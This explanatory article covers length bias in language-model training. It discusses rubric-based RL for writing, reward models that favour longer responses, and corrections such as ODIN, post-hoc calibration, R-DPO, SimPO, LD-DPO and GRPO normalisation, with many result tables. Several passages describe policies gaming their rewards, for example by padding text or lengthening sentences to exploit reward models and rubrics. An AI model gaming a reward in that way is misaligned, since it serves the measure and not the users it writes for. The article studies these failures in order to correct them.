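| Qwen3.5-27B | Round 1 rubrics | Round 2 rubrics | Round 3 rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
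| Trained on round 1 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Trained on rounds 1 and 2 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

Training on the round 1 rubrics alone raised the model's score on those rubrics by 2.9 points but lowered its score on the round 2 rubrics by 3.4. The finished model's score of 9.6 on the round 3 rubrics is the fairest measure of its performance, because it had not trained on them. Claude 5.5 Opus also scored 9.6 on the round 3 rubrics without any of this training.

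Under the round 2 rubrics, seven of nine other models, including the untrained Qwen, also scored above the human authors. GPT-5.6 scored 11.5. The team had designed these rubrics to expose one model's faults, so they did not necessarily expose those of others.

For the other two kinds of writing, the researchers did one round. On continuations of novels by Nobel and Pulitzer Prize winners, the trained model's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of the next best model, Claude 5 Opus, at 6.8. On Wikipedia sections it rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9. The researchers suspect the judge was too weak for this task. When they used the untrained Qwen3.5-27B as a judge, it ranked AI stories and Wikipedia sections above human ones even with the revised rubrics. Wikipedia sections on obscure topics also require facts that a fairly small model may not have learned.

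In blind comparisons, researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times to 2 for sections of their own papers, and 19 times to 1 for stories. They noticed that the untrained model tried to fit the whole paper into each section, and filled stories with clichéd similes. Jason Weston, one of the project's leaders, announced that "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that the human evidence is just 38 judgements. They compared the trained model only with its untrained version, so they don't show that it writes as well as the experts. Li and colleagues are more cautious in their report, and warn that the rubrics may be biased towards their own model and don't fully capture expert quality.

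### Sentences that doubled in length

RL-XAR also changed features that its story rubrics didn't control. The average sentence grew from 13.4 words to 27.1, while the human authors averaged 17.1. The team then tried adding a second reward, which a program calculates from 12 features of each story, including sentence length, paragraphing and punctuation. A feature gets full credit if it is within one standard deviation of its value in the human original, and progressively less as the difference grows to four standard deviations. The program multiplies the rubric reward by the average of the 12 scores.

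| | Human authors | Before training | Rubric only | Rubric and program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Rubric score | 10 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The rubric score was the same with and without the program, so the model could get that score without long sentences. Code is an easy way to prevent this kind of drift once someone has noticed it.

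### Could enough criteria capture quality?

*On Slop* then replaced the single judge with a program that counts typical AI phrases and a panel of AI critics, each of which looks for one kind of flaw in the thinking. A model revised each paragraph until few flaws remained, usually over six rounds. In a blind test on 40 new paragraphs, the author clearly preferred the results to a one-step AI rewrite, and chose between them and the human originals at chance level. A narrow question seems easier for a judge than "Which is better?", and each newly discovered fault can become another narrow question.

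Yet the author also calls a paragraph from this process "a bit flat", a fault that none of the critics was looking for. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLAC* that the relevant criteria are often implicit and too numerous to check, so any practical list gives an incomplete assessment. They instead train a critic to find the most likely failure in each response, and they check only that. Sibley's argument goes further, implying that no list of non-aesthetic features could guarantee that a text is moving or tightly knit. Rubrics avoid this objection by using terms such as "cohesive" in their criteria, but then the judge has to know what cohesive writing is.

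A rubric can be useful without being complete, but it has to cover the qualities that would otherwise get worse, and these change during training. In Meta's experiment, one round of training created faults that the existing rubrics missed. In the experiments by Motwani and colleagues, a single criterion stopped helping after about 100 steps. Revising the criteria during training therefore looks more promising than trying to write a complete list beforehand.

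The revisions need a standard from outside the judge, because a judge that rates AI prose highly will not mark it as a fault. RL-XAR takes both its standard and its target length from expert texts. But there is no expert original for the answer to the parent who asks about autumn leaves, so a developer needs another way to set the answer's length.

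## Fitting a reward model without rewarding length

Early reward models mostly learned to give longer responses higher scores, although a reward model could learn the right length for each request from people's choices. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the apparent success of preference optimisation came from rewarding length.

They fitted reward models to three datasets, then used PPO to train language models with 7 billion parameters against those reward models. In WebGPT, people had compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model had written both replies in each conversation, one of them after being told, for example, to be unhelpful. Training lengthened the average response from 100 to 230 tokens for WebGPT, from 203 to 257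 for Stack and from 59 to 94 for RLCD.

When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the WebGPT model gave a one-sentence answer about muscle memory before training. After training, it gave a seven-sentence answer that included the suggestion that some people choose to stay in the same position while they sleep.

### Comparing responses of similar length

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the team grouped the responses from before and after training by length, with each group spanning 20 tokens. They calculated the rise in average reward within each group, then averaged these rises, weighting each by the number of responses in the group. If training had only moved responses into groups with longer responses and higher rewards, this average would be zero.

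| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at a given length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The figure for WebGPT is less certain because few responses from before training were as long as those from after it. A stronger KL penalty made the comparison fairer by keeping the trained model's responses to about 120 tokens, and the share was still only 15%. Stack's share may be higher partly because its responses were already close to the maximum length before training, so the model couldn't gain much by extending them.

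### A reward that only counts tokens

The team then replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A WebGPT response of 156 tokens earns 1, and one of 78 tokens earns 0.5, whatever they say. A panel of AI judges compared the results with responses from the model before PPO:

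| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| PPO with the length-only reward and no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight responses, no PPO | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. This may be partly because the judges liked long responses, as Singhal and colleagues warn, but training for length had also changed something else about the responses. On WebGPT, the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight responses averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won.

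The researchers suspect the advantage comes from the KL penalty, which discourages repetition more than the kind of detail the original model might plausibly have included. Without the penalty, most of the advantage disappeared on RLCD and about half on WebGPT, but almost none on Stack. So some of the improvement that developers attribute to a learned reward may come from optimizing for length while a penalty keeps the extra text sensible.

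### Why the reward models relied on length

The comparisons favoured longer texts only slightly, but the reward models trained on them favoured length strongly. The preferred text was the longer one in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. When the reward models scored eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively.

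To find out how, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the two scores for each pair during training. For most pairs it stayed near zero, meaning that the reward model never learned to predict confidently which text people preferred. When the model did confidently favor one text, it was usually the longer one, whether or not people had preferred it. Reward models may rely on length when they fail to learn what else influenced people's choices.

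The direction of the length bias depends on the task. The team also fitted a reward model to judgements of which response was less harmful, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. Training with this reward model did not make responses longer. Short refusals are often harmless, so brevity was an easy feature for the reward model to learn.

One remedy is to balance the data so that knowing which text is longer doesn't help predict which one was preferred. If the preferred text is 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 200, the developer drops 100 of the 300 pairs, then balances the pairs at every other length difference in the same way.

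| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation with length, all data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with length, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length but left a reward model barely better than guessing. Some loss of accuracy is to be expected, because longer texts were still preferred more often in the test pairs. But always choosing the longer text would have been right 55.7% of the time, so even the original reward model had learned little beyond length.

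The results on Stack were more encouraging. The balanced reward model still predicted choices reasonably well, and the language model trained against it wrote responses of 148 tokens, shorter than before training. The AI judges preferred these responses to those from ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons. The technical answers in Stack may have contained other features that the reward model could learn easily enough once length no longer predicted the choices. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward hardly changed, so balanced data does not guarantee an unbiased reward model.

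The team also added pairs that ranked an answer to the question above an answer to a different question. This was the only change to the reward models that reduced the correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy on any of them, though correlations of 0.35 to 0.43 remained.

### When a longer answer deserves to win

Removing every connection between reward and length makes sense only if length has nothing to do with quality. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide quality into two parts:

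quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of offensive language. Information mass is the amount of information in a response, which usually grows with length. The researchers measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the response is to someone who knows the question.

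In one study, GPT-4 rewrote its own answers in various ways and then judged the new versions against the originals. Answers pasted three times were much longer but added no information, and they lost more often than they won. So did answers that GPT-4 had filled with broad, unrelated details. But detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. A prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against its ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

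GPT-4's choices therefore did not depend on length alone. It may still have favored more information than a reader would want. In one example, where the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose a much longer answer than people did. Conditional entropy also does not show how much information is enough, because an irrelevant fact can be just as unpredictable as a useful one.

A longer answer can deserve a higher reward when it tells the reader more. For example, a 200-word answer about autumn leaves might give a biology student facts that a 40-word answer leaves out. Stretching the 40-word answer to 200 words by restating it would teach the student nothing more. A good reward for this student would therefore be higher for the informative long answer than for the short one, but no higher for the padded answer than for the short one. Across many answers, such a reward would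 still correlate with length, because answers that contain more information tend to be longer.

One of Singhal's examples shows the same thing. Before PPO, the model answered a quiz question by saying that a strong magnet would separate paper cups from plastic ones. After PPO, it chose iron nails and aluminium nails, and explained at length why the other options were wrong. A reward model would be right to prefer the second answer, even if it did so only because that answer was longer.

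Correcting length bias therefore requires deciding how much of the connection between reward and length is a mistake. Comparisons alone don't show this, so each method relies on an assumption about it.

### Two scores from one model

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model to give two scores, one for quality and one for length, and then discards the length score. A reward model turns a text into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer computes a score as a weighted sum of them. ODIN has two sets of weights, w_Q and w_L, which it applies to the same features to compute the quality score r_Q and the length score r_L.

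The training loss has three parts. The first is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the sum r_Q + r_L, so the two scores together have to predict people's choices. The second is

|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length),

which pushes the correlation between the quality score and length towards zero and the correlation between the length score and length towards 1. The third, |w_Q · w_L|, pushes the two sets of weights towards being perpendicular, so that they draw on different information. The developers also fix the scale of the weights, since otherwise the model could satisfy the last two parts by setting w_Q to zero.

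The team tested this on conversations from OpenAssistant, a public dataset in which people had preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 for an ordinary reward model to 0.01 for ODIN's quality score, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The team also trained language models with each kind of reward and selected ones whose responses had similar average lengths. Eight students compared the responses and generally preferred those from the models trained with ODIN.

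The method assumes that quality and length are uncorrelated, so if longer responses are better on average, it discards some of what made them better. It also measures the correlation across responses to many prompts, so a reward can be uncorrelated with length overall and still be higher for the longer of two responses to the same prompt. This seems to be true of ODIN's reward. It matched people's choices 82.4% of the time when they chose the longer response but only 45.4% of the time when they chose the shorter one. These figures imply that it picked the longer response in about 73% of pairs, compared with 66% for people and 78% for the ordinary reward model.

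### A weak model that learns the shortcuts

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) use two separate models instead of one model that gives two scores. The method is called a product of experts because it multiplies the models' predictions. The main expert has 7 billion parameters. The bias-only expert has 560 million, learns faster and receives text with random noise added. The noise should make it hard for this model to extract what a response says, but it can still distinguish long responses from short ones.

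During training, the combined prediction has to match people's choices. If the bias-only expert already predicts that people will choose the longer response, the main expert improves the combined prediction more by learning what the other misses than by learning the same rule. The developers then discard the bias-only expert and use the main one as the reward.

On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, PPO lengthened the average response from 513 to 689 tokens with an ordinary reward model and to 586 with the main expert. Human judges preferred the shorter responses, which had a win rate of 57% with ties counted as half. But the correlation between reward and length fell only modestly for three base models, from 0.39 to 0.24, from 0.26 to 0.24 and from 0.18 to 0.14.

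Unlike ODIN, this method doesn't require measuring length. It assumes that whatever a small model can learn from blurred text is bias and that the rest is quality. Both assumptions are doubtful. A small model might learn to recognise rude or irrelevant answers, which people are right to reject. When Shen and colleagues tried experts of several sizes, the bias-only expert's accuracy was always within one percentage point of the main expert's. Probably either the bias-only expert had learned some genuine signs of quality or the main expert had learned little besides shortcuts.

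### Subtracting the average for each length

A developer who already has a reward model may not want to train another. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores afterwards. They treat each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(length of y)

The estimate of b at a given length comes from the scores of many responses of about that length. The simplest method averages them. A better method fits a straight line to these scores against length, giving the most weight to the responses closest to the given length and reducing the influence of outliers. Subtracting the estimate from each score gives the corrected reward.

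Suppose a reward model's scores average 1.0 for responses of about 40 words and 3.0 for responses of about 200 words. It gives the shorter answer about autumn leaves 1.8 and the longer one 3.2, so the longer one is ahead by 1.4. The correction subtracts the average score for each answer's length, which leaves 0.8 and 0.2 and puts the shorter one ahead by 0.6.

This correction needs plenty of responses at every length and a bias that changes gradually with length. Its critical assumption, which Huang and colleagues state, is that the true difference in quality between two responses averages zero whatever their lengths. In the earlier example, answers of n sentences have a true value of 6·ln(n) − 0.5n, so a perfect reward model would give an average of 5.1 to those with 3 sentences and 8.9 to those with 12. The correction would subtract these averages and leave the typical answer of either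 length with a score of zero, so the reward would no longer reflect that 12 sentences are better than 3.

Actual reward models are far from perfect, and the correction often helps them. Across 33 of them, it raised the average score on RewardBench, a collection of pairs for testing reward models, by 3.11 points. It changed the scores of strongly biased models most. Correcting 300,000 responses takes 30 seconds on a single processor. On a benchmark where longer responses more often deserved to win, the correction would have raised scores less or lowered them, and a gain on fixed pairs doesn't show that the corrected reward would stay reliable when a model is trained to maximise it.

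### Fitting a curve to the bias

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* by Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), a small neural network estimates the length bias, and the reward model then learns to avoid it. The researchers first train an ordinary reward model without correcting for length. The small network learns to predict that model's reward from the length of a response alone. The reward model then continues training on the comparisons, with an extra term that pushes the correlation between its rewards and the small network's predictions towards zero. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps because the bias changes as the reward model does.

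The fitted curve rose steeply and almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. A correction that subtracts the same amount per token would therefore be too weak for short responses, too strong for long ones, or both.

The researchers split their test pairs by whether people had preferred the longer response, which they had in 58% of cases. The last column follows from the other two:

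| Reward model (Qwen2.5-7B) | Accuracy when people chose the longer response | Accuracy when people chose the shorter one | How often the model chose the longer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |

The fitted curve brought the reward model's preference for longer responses close to people's, and overall accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. With another base model, Gemma2-9B, the corrected reward model chose the longer response about 54% of the time, slightly less often than people did.

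The language model trained with DPO on comparisons relabelled by the corrected Qwen reward model wrote 174 tokens on average instead of 254. Its win rate against the pre-DPO model, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 62% to 67%. Zhao and colleagues say they don't know whether the correlation between reward and length should be zero. People often like detailed answers, and some requests ask for them.

A reward model can be trained to prefer the longer response only as often as people do. This is a more modest target than zero correlation between reward and length, and a developer can check it with any set of human comparisons. It leaves people's length bias in place, but the check shows whether the reward model has exaggerated that bias.

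### Asking what would happen at another length

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) define an unbiased reward as one that is counterfactually invariant to length. This means that a response's reward would be the same if the response had been longer or shorter and everything that length does not affect had stayed the same.

Testing directly whether a reward model is invariant to length would require two versions of each response that differ only in length. Wang and colleagues point out that it is very hard to say what a response of 100 tokens would have been at 50. They therefore use a weaker condition, that rewards should be statistically independent of length, which follows from invariance in their causal model. During training, they group responses by length and penalise the reward model when the distribution of rewards differs between groups. Two groups with the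 same average reward can still incur the penalty if the spread of their rewards differs.

In rankings of 50 responses to each prompt, a stronger penalty moved shorter responses up. Language models trained with the new reward also had higher win rates than those trained with an ordinary reward and a length penalty when their responses were of similar length.

Wang and colleagues state that independence does not guarantee invariance. Whether invariance requires independence depends on their causal model, in which the parts of a response that length does not affect are also unrelated to length. But people often write a long answer because they have a lot to say. A reward that counted useful facts would not change if someone padded an answer, so it would be invariant to length. It would still be penalized, because longer answers would score higher on average.

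A second version of the method reduces this problem by comparing groups separately within the chosen and the rejected responses. Longer responses can then get a higher average reward if people chose them more often, but among the chosen responses they get no extra reward for length.

### Newer reward models that penalise length

By 2026, some developers had selected training data to stop their reward models from preferring long responses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models to see whether this had worked. Four were recent, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, and the fifth was an older OpenAssistant model based on the language model DeBERTa.

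The researchers used school mathematics problems, where correctness doesn't depend on length. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and a wrong one, averaging 184. It then wrote a longer version of the correct solution, averaging 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should score the short and long correct solutions above the wrong one equally often.

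| Reward model | Concise correct solution beats wrong one | Verbose correct solution beats wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when they were about equally long, and it succeeded with the verbose correct ones because of their length. The four newer models were instead biased against verbose solutions. AllenAI's model preferred a wrong solution to a correct one 44% of the time when the correct one was verbose, and 19% of the time when it was concise. Fein and colleagues conclude that attempts to remove the bias toward length can overcorrect. The rewriting may have introduced some mistakes, which would make the newer models look more biased than they are. A reward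 model could also reasonably mark down a 477-word solution to a simple sum for being tiresome, as long as it doesn't then prefer a wrong answer.

The same four models still tended to give higher scores to longer responses on RewardBench 2, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. A single overall correlation can therefore make a reward model appear to favour length even when it penalises extra words in the case that a developer can check. The benchmark's longer responses may often have been better, or the models may treat length differently in mathematics and conversation.

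### Removing a direction from the features

Fein and colleagues also propose a correction that works inside an existing reward model. They run the verbose and concise versions of the correct solutions through the model and record the features just before the last layer. They average the features for each version and subtract one average from the other. The difference, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction p that separates verbose solutions from concise ones. They then remove the part of each new text's features h that lies along this direction:

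h_new = h − (p · h) p

If p were (1, 0) and the features were (3, 4), the corrected features would be (0, 4).

The correction can counteract a bias for or against verbosity. In a reward model whose last layer computes a weighted sum w · h, it changes the score by −(p · h)(w · p). Verbose texts therefore lose points if the model rewards verbosity (w · p > 0) and gain points if it penalises verbosity (w · p < 0).

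After the correction, AllenAI's model scored the verbose correct solution above the wrong one 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, and Skywork-Qwen-8B did so 81.4% of the time, up from 71.0%. DeBERTa fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about the same as its accuracy on concise solutions, because length had been its only basis for scoring the correct solution higher. Accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than one point for the four newer models. Skywork-Llama-8B improved by only about two points on verbose solutions, so much of its bias remained.

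Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers count this as no worse than before, but they would have accepted a drop of up to 5 points, about the gap between first and fifth place on the benchmark's leaderboard.

They then compared their method with Huang's calibration in best-of-n selection, with 64 responses to each of 512 prompts. Across all prompts, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n chooses between responses to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts matters more here. Its average size was 0.10 before any correction, 0.12 after calibration and 0.04 after removing the direction.

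Calibration fails here because much of the overall connection between length and score comes from differences between prompts. Suppose that requests for essays get long responses with high scores, requests for definitions get short ones with low scores, and length makes no difference among the responses to any one request. Calibration would subtract points from long responses because they score higher overall, giving the shortest essay an unearned advantage over the other essays. In the experiment, calibration changed the correlation between length and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's scores for responses to the same prompt from slightly positive (0.09) to more strongly negative (−0.23).

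On mathematics problems, removing the direction raised the accuracy of best-of-n selection from 62.1% to 62.8%, while calibration lowered it to 61.2%. Both changes are small, and a correction for length could hardly have a large effect when answers are judged on correctness.

The method also assumes that the model represents verbosity mainly along one direction. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, a simple classifier could still partly distinguish verbose solutions from concise ones after the researchers removed that direction. The technique did not work for the tendency to agree with users, because removing the direction for agreement also made the reward models less likely to agree with users who were right.

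For open-ended writing, the main difficulty is finding a direction that captures only length. In mathematics, the researchers could change the length of a solution while keeping its answer correct. For the 512 general prompts, they built a new direction from a separate set of prompts, comparing the two longest responses to each prompt with the two shortest. Those responses also differ in content, so removing the direction could remove some of the reward for useful information along with the reward for length.

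A developer could separate length from content more cleanly by pairing texts with padded versions that add no content. A second set of pairs, in which the extra words add facts the reader asked for, would show whether the corrected reward model still rewards those facts.

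## Choosing a training algorithm: how DPO and GRPO change length

Judgements from people and reward models apply to whole responses, but training changes the probabilities of individual tokens. Every training algorithm therefore has to combine values across a response's tokens, and how it does this can change how much the policy writes even if the judgements are fair. DPO sums the tokens' log-probabilities relative to a reference model, and the usual correction is to divide this sum by the response's length. Since GRPO already divides by length, it is usually corrected by removing that division.

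### How DPO adds up tokens

DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy so that each response has an implicit reward of β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), apart from a term that cancels in a comparison. If y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one, the loss is

−log σ(β · log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))).

The logarithm turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum, so the implicit reward adds up over the tokens:

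implicit reward = β · Σ log(π(token) / π_ref(token)).

Suppose training has made every token in two responses about 1% more likely, so that each log-ratio is 0.01, and β is 0.1. A response of 100 tokens has an implicit reward of 0.1, and one of 300 tokens has 0.3, even though the change per token is the same. Dividing each reward by the response's length gives 0.001 for both.

If the chosen response is the longer one, slightly raising the log-ratio of every token lowers the loss without the policy learning what made that response better. Every token except the last also continues the response instead of ending it, so this increase can make the policy write more. The sum doesn't always favour the longer response, since log-ratios of −0.01 would put the shorter one ahead by 0.2. But if longer responses win slightly more often, even for good reasons, raising every log-ratio is an easy way to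 lower the loss.

DPO can increase length by much more than the difference between the chosen and rejected responses in the data. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained models with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations and on OpenAI's Reddit summaries. The chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens in the conversations and the rejected ones 75.7, while the averages for the summaries were 37.9 and 35.2. The trained models wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data.

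The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the training data, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in the reward on the policy's own responses. A developer who checked only the training data would have missed this length bias.

### A price for each token

Park and colleagues correct this by starting from a reward of r(x, y) − α|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens and α is a price per token. The best policy is then

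π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − α|y|) / β).

Solving for r now gives the implicit reward plus α|y|, along with the term that cancels. The loss of this method, R-DPO, is therefore

−log σ(implicit reward of y_w − implicit reward of y_l + α(|y_w| − |y_l|)).

The new term penalizes length even though it has a plus sign. Suppose α is 0.01, the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100. The term adds 2, so before any training the formula already gives the chosen response an 88% chance of winning, and training on the pair changes the policy little. If the lengths are swapped, the term is −2, the chance is 12%, and the pair has about seven times as much weight in training. Under ordinary DPO the two pairs would start with equal weight.

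At the same β, the length term made responses much shorter without significantly changing their win rate, as judged by GPT-4. The team also compared models with similar average response lengths, some kept short by the length term and others by a large β. The models with the length term had win rates almost 20% higher on the conversations and almost 15% higher on the summaries.

The length term also changed when the win rate peaked. On the conversations, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its responses were already almost twice as long as before training. With the length term, the win rate kept rising for two passes and ended higher. The team suspects that ordinary DPO exploits length first and then fails to learn subtler preferences. That can't fully explain early peaks, because Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later found that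 win rates still rose and then fell with a correction for length.

R-DPO applies the same length penalty per token to every prompt. It therefore penalizes useful detail in an answer about autumn leaves for a biology student as much as unwanted detail in an answer for a parent.

### Averaging instead of adding

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace the sum with an average and drop the reference model. Their reward is

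(β / |y|) · log π(y|x),

and the loss is

−log σ(reward of y_w − reward of y_l − γ).

The margin γ makes training continue until the chosen response is clearly ahead. For example, suppose β is 2, γ is 1, and the typical token probability is 0.6 in the chosen response and 0.5 in the rejected one. The chosen response leads by 2 · ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.36, whatever the two lengths are. This is less than γ, so the pair still has a strong effect on training.

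Part of the motivation was that DPO's implicit reward compares the policy's probability for a response with the reference model's, but the reference model isn't used when the policy generates text. After DPO training, the rejected response still had the higher average log-probability under the policy in almost half of the pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly.

The team tested SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own answers. The win rates below are length-controlled, or statistically corrected to reduce the advantage of longer answers.

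| Starting model | DPO win rate | SimPO win rate | SimPO's length compared with DPO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1% | 21.5% | 26% longer |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8% | 32.1% | 21% longer |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2% | 22.0% | 13% longer |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3% | 44.7% | 3% shorter |

Models trained with SimPO won more often, but in three of the four cases their responses were also longer. Dividing by length removes one reason for responses to grow, but it doesn't guarantee short ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore overstates the effect when it describes the division as naturally preventing length bias.

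The team also added the division to DPO and changed nothing else. With Mistral-Base, the win rate rose from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost as high as SimPO's. With Mistral-Instruct, it fell from 26.8% to 21.7%. The Mistral-Base data had a strong length bias, while the chosen and rejected responses for Mistral-Instruct had similar lengths. So the division seems to help when the data has a length bias to correct, but it can lower the win rate otherwise.

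Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, reaches a compatible conclusion from theory. If an AI judge's reward equals the quality the developer wants times the number of tokens, dividing the reward by length recovers that quality. Malladi worked backwards from the division to an assumption that would justify it, and warns against treating the result as a general rule. The assumption doesn't fit a judge that rewards extra detail only up to a point, or a person who wants a thorough answer.

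SimPO also drops the explicit constraint on how far the policy moves from its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that a small learning rate usually still kept the policy close. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at the learning rate of their released model, its score on school mathematics fell from 78.5% to 57.4%. Halving the rate kept the score at 77.0% but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 53.7% to 44.6%.

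### Discounting the extra tokens

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the sum but give less weight to the part of the longer response that extends beyond the length of the shorter one. In their method, LD-DPO, the log-probability of the longer response becomes

Σ log π(token), over the shared length, + α · Σ log π(token), over the rest,

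with α between 0 and 1. This α is a discount rather than R-DPO's price. In the example with 100 and 300 tokens, and with the same discount for the reference model, the longer response has an implicit reward of 0.3 if α is 1, 0.2 if α is 0.5 and 0.1 if α is 0.

Their theoretical argument is that the DPO loss is more sensitive to the probability of a longer response, because that probability is smaller. But the loss is equally sensitive to the two responses' *log*-probabilities, so this argument depends on the choice of scale. A better argument is that a longer response contributes more tokens to each update.

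The discount assumes that the end of a long response matters less than the beginning. This is risky for an essay that starts well but becomes incoherent, or for a story whose ending makes it worth reading. In the experiments, the best values of α for three chat models were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and ignoring the extra tokens completely gave worse results.

These are the team's AlpacaEval 2 results for two of the models, again with length-controlled win rates:

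| Method | Llama-3-8B: tokens | Llama-3-8B: win rate | Qwen2-7B: tokens | Qwen2-7B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 326 | 38.3% | 373 | 34.1% |
| DPO | 393 | 40.2% | 437 | 35.6% |
| R-DPO | 318 | 41.1% | 365 | 38.9% |
| SimPO | 374 | 39.1% | 430 | 35.1% |
| LD-DPO | 308 | 44.0% | 356 | 40.9% |

LD-DPO had the highest win rate in all six of the team's settings, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers tried ten values of α for LD-DPO and report only one hyperparameter setting for SimPO. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO beat DPO by 4.4 points in the SimPO paper but lost to it by 1.1 points in the LD-DPO paper.

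R-DPO has better independent support as a way to control length, because neither of these teams invented it. Its answers on AlpacaEval 2 were shorter than DPO's in all eleven settings in the two papers. Its length-controlled win rate was higher in only seven, so the evidence that it improves quality is weaker. All these results come from 2024 and from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

### How GRPO divides by length

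GRPO receives its reward from outside, so a longer response doesn't get a higher reward just by having more tokens to add up. The problem arises when GRPO spreads the reward over the tokens. Leaving out a limit on the size of each change, GRPO maximises

(1/G) · Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) · Σₜ ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ.

G is the number of responses in the group, and ρᵢₜ is the probability of token t in response i divided by its probability before the update. The advantage Aᵢ is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. All tokens in a response share the same advantage, so the update weights each one in proportion to Aᵢ/|yᵢ|.

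Take two responses, one of 100 tokens and one of 300. If both are correct and have an advantage of 1, or both are wrong and have an advantage of −1, the pushes are:

| | 100 tokens | 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | +0.010 per token | +0.003 per token |
| Both wrong | −0.010 per token | −0.003 per token |

The important decision is whether to stop after token 100, as the first response does, or continue, as the second does. If the text so far is heading for a correct answer, training encourages stopping more than continuing. If it has already gone wrong, training discourages both, but stopping more strongly, so the policy learns to keep writing.

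The pushes towards shorter correct responses and longer wrong ones cancel on average if a response is equally likely to be correct whether it stops or continues. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore considers the bias fairly minor in GRPO, but more serious in GSPO, a variant that limits changes at the level of whole responses instead of single tokens. The paper also predicts that low accuracy makes responses longer and high accuracy makes them shorter.

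### Removing the division

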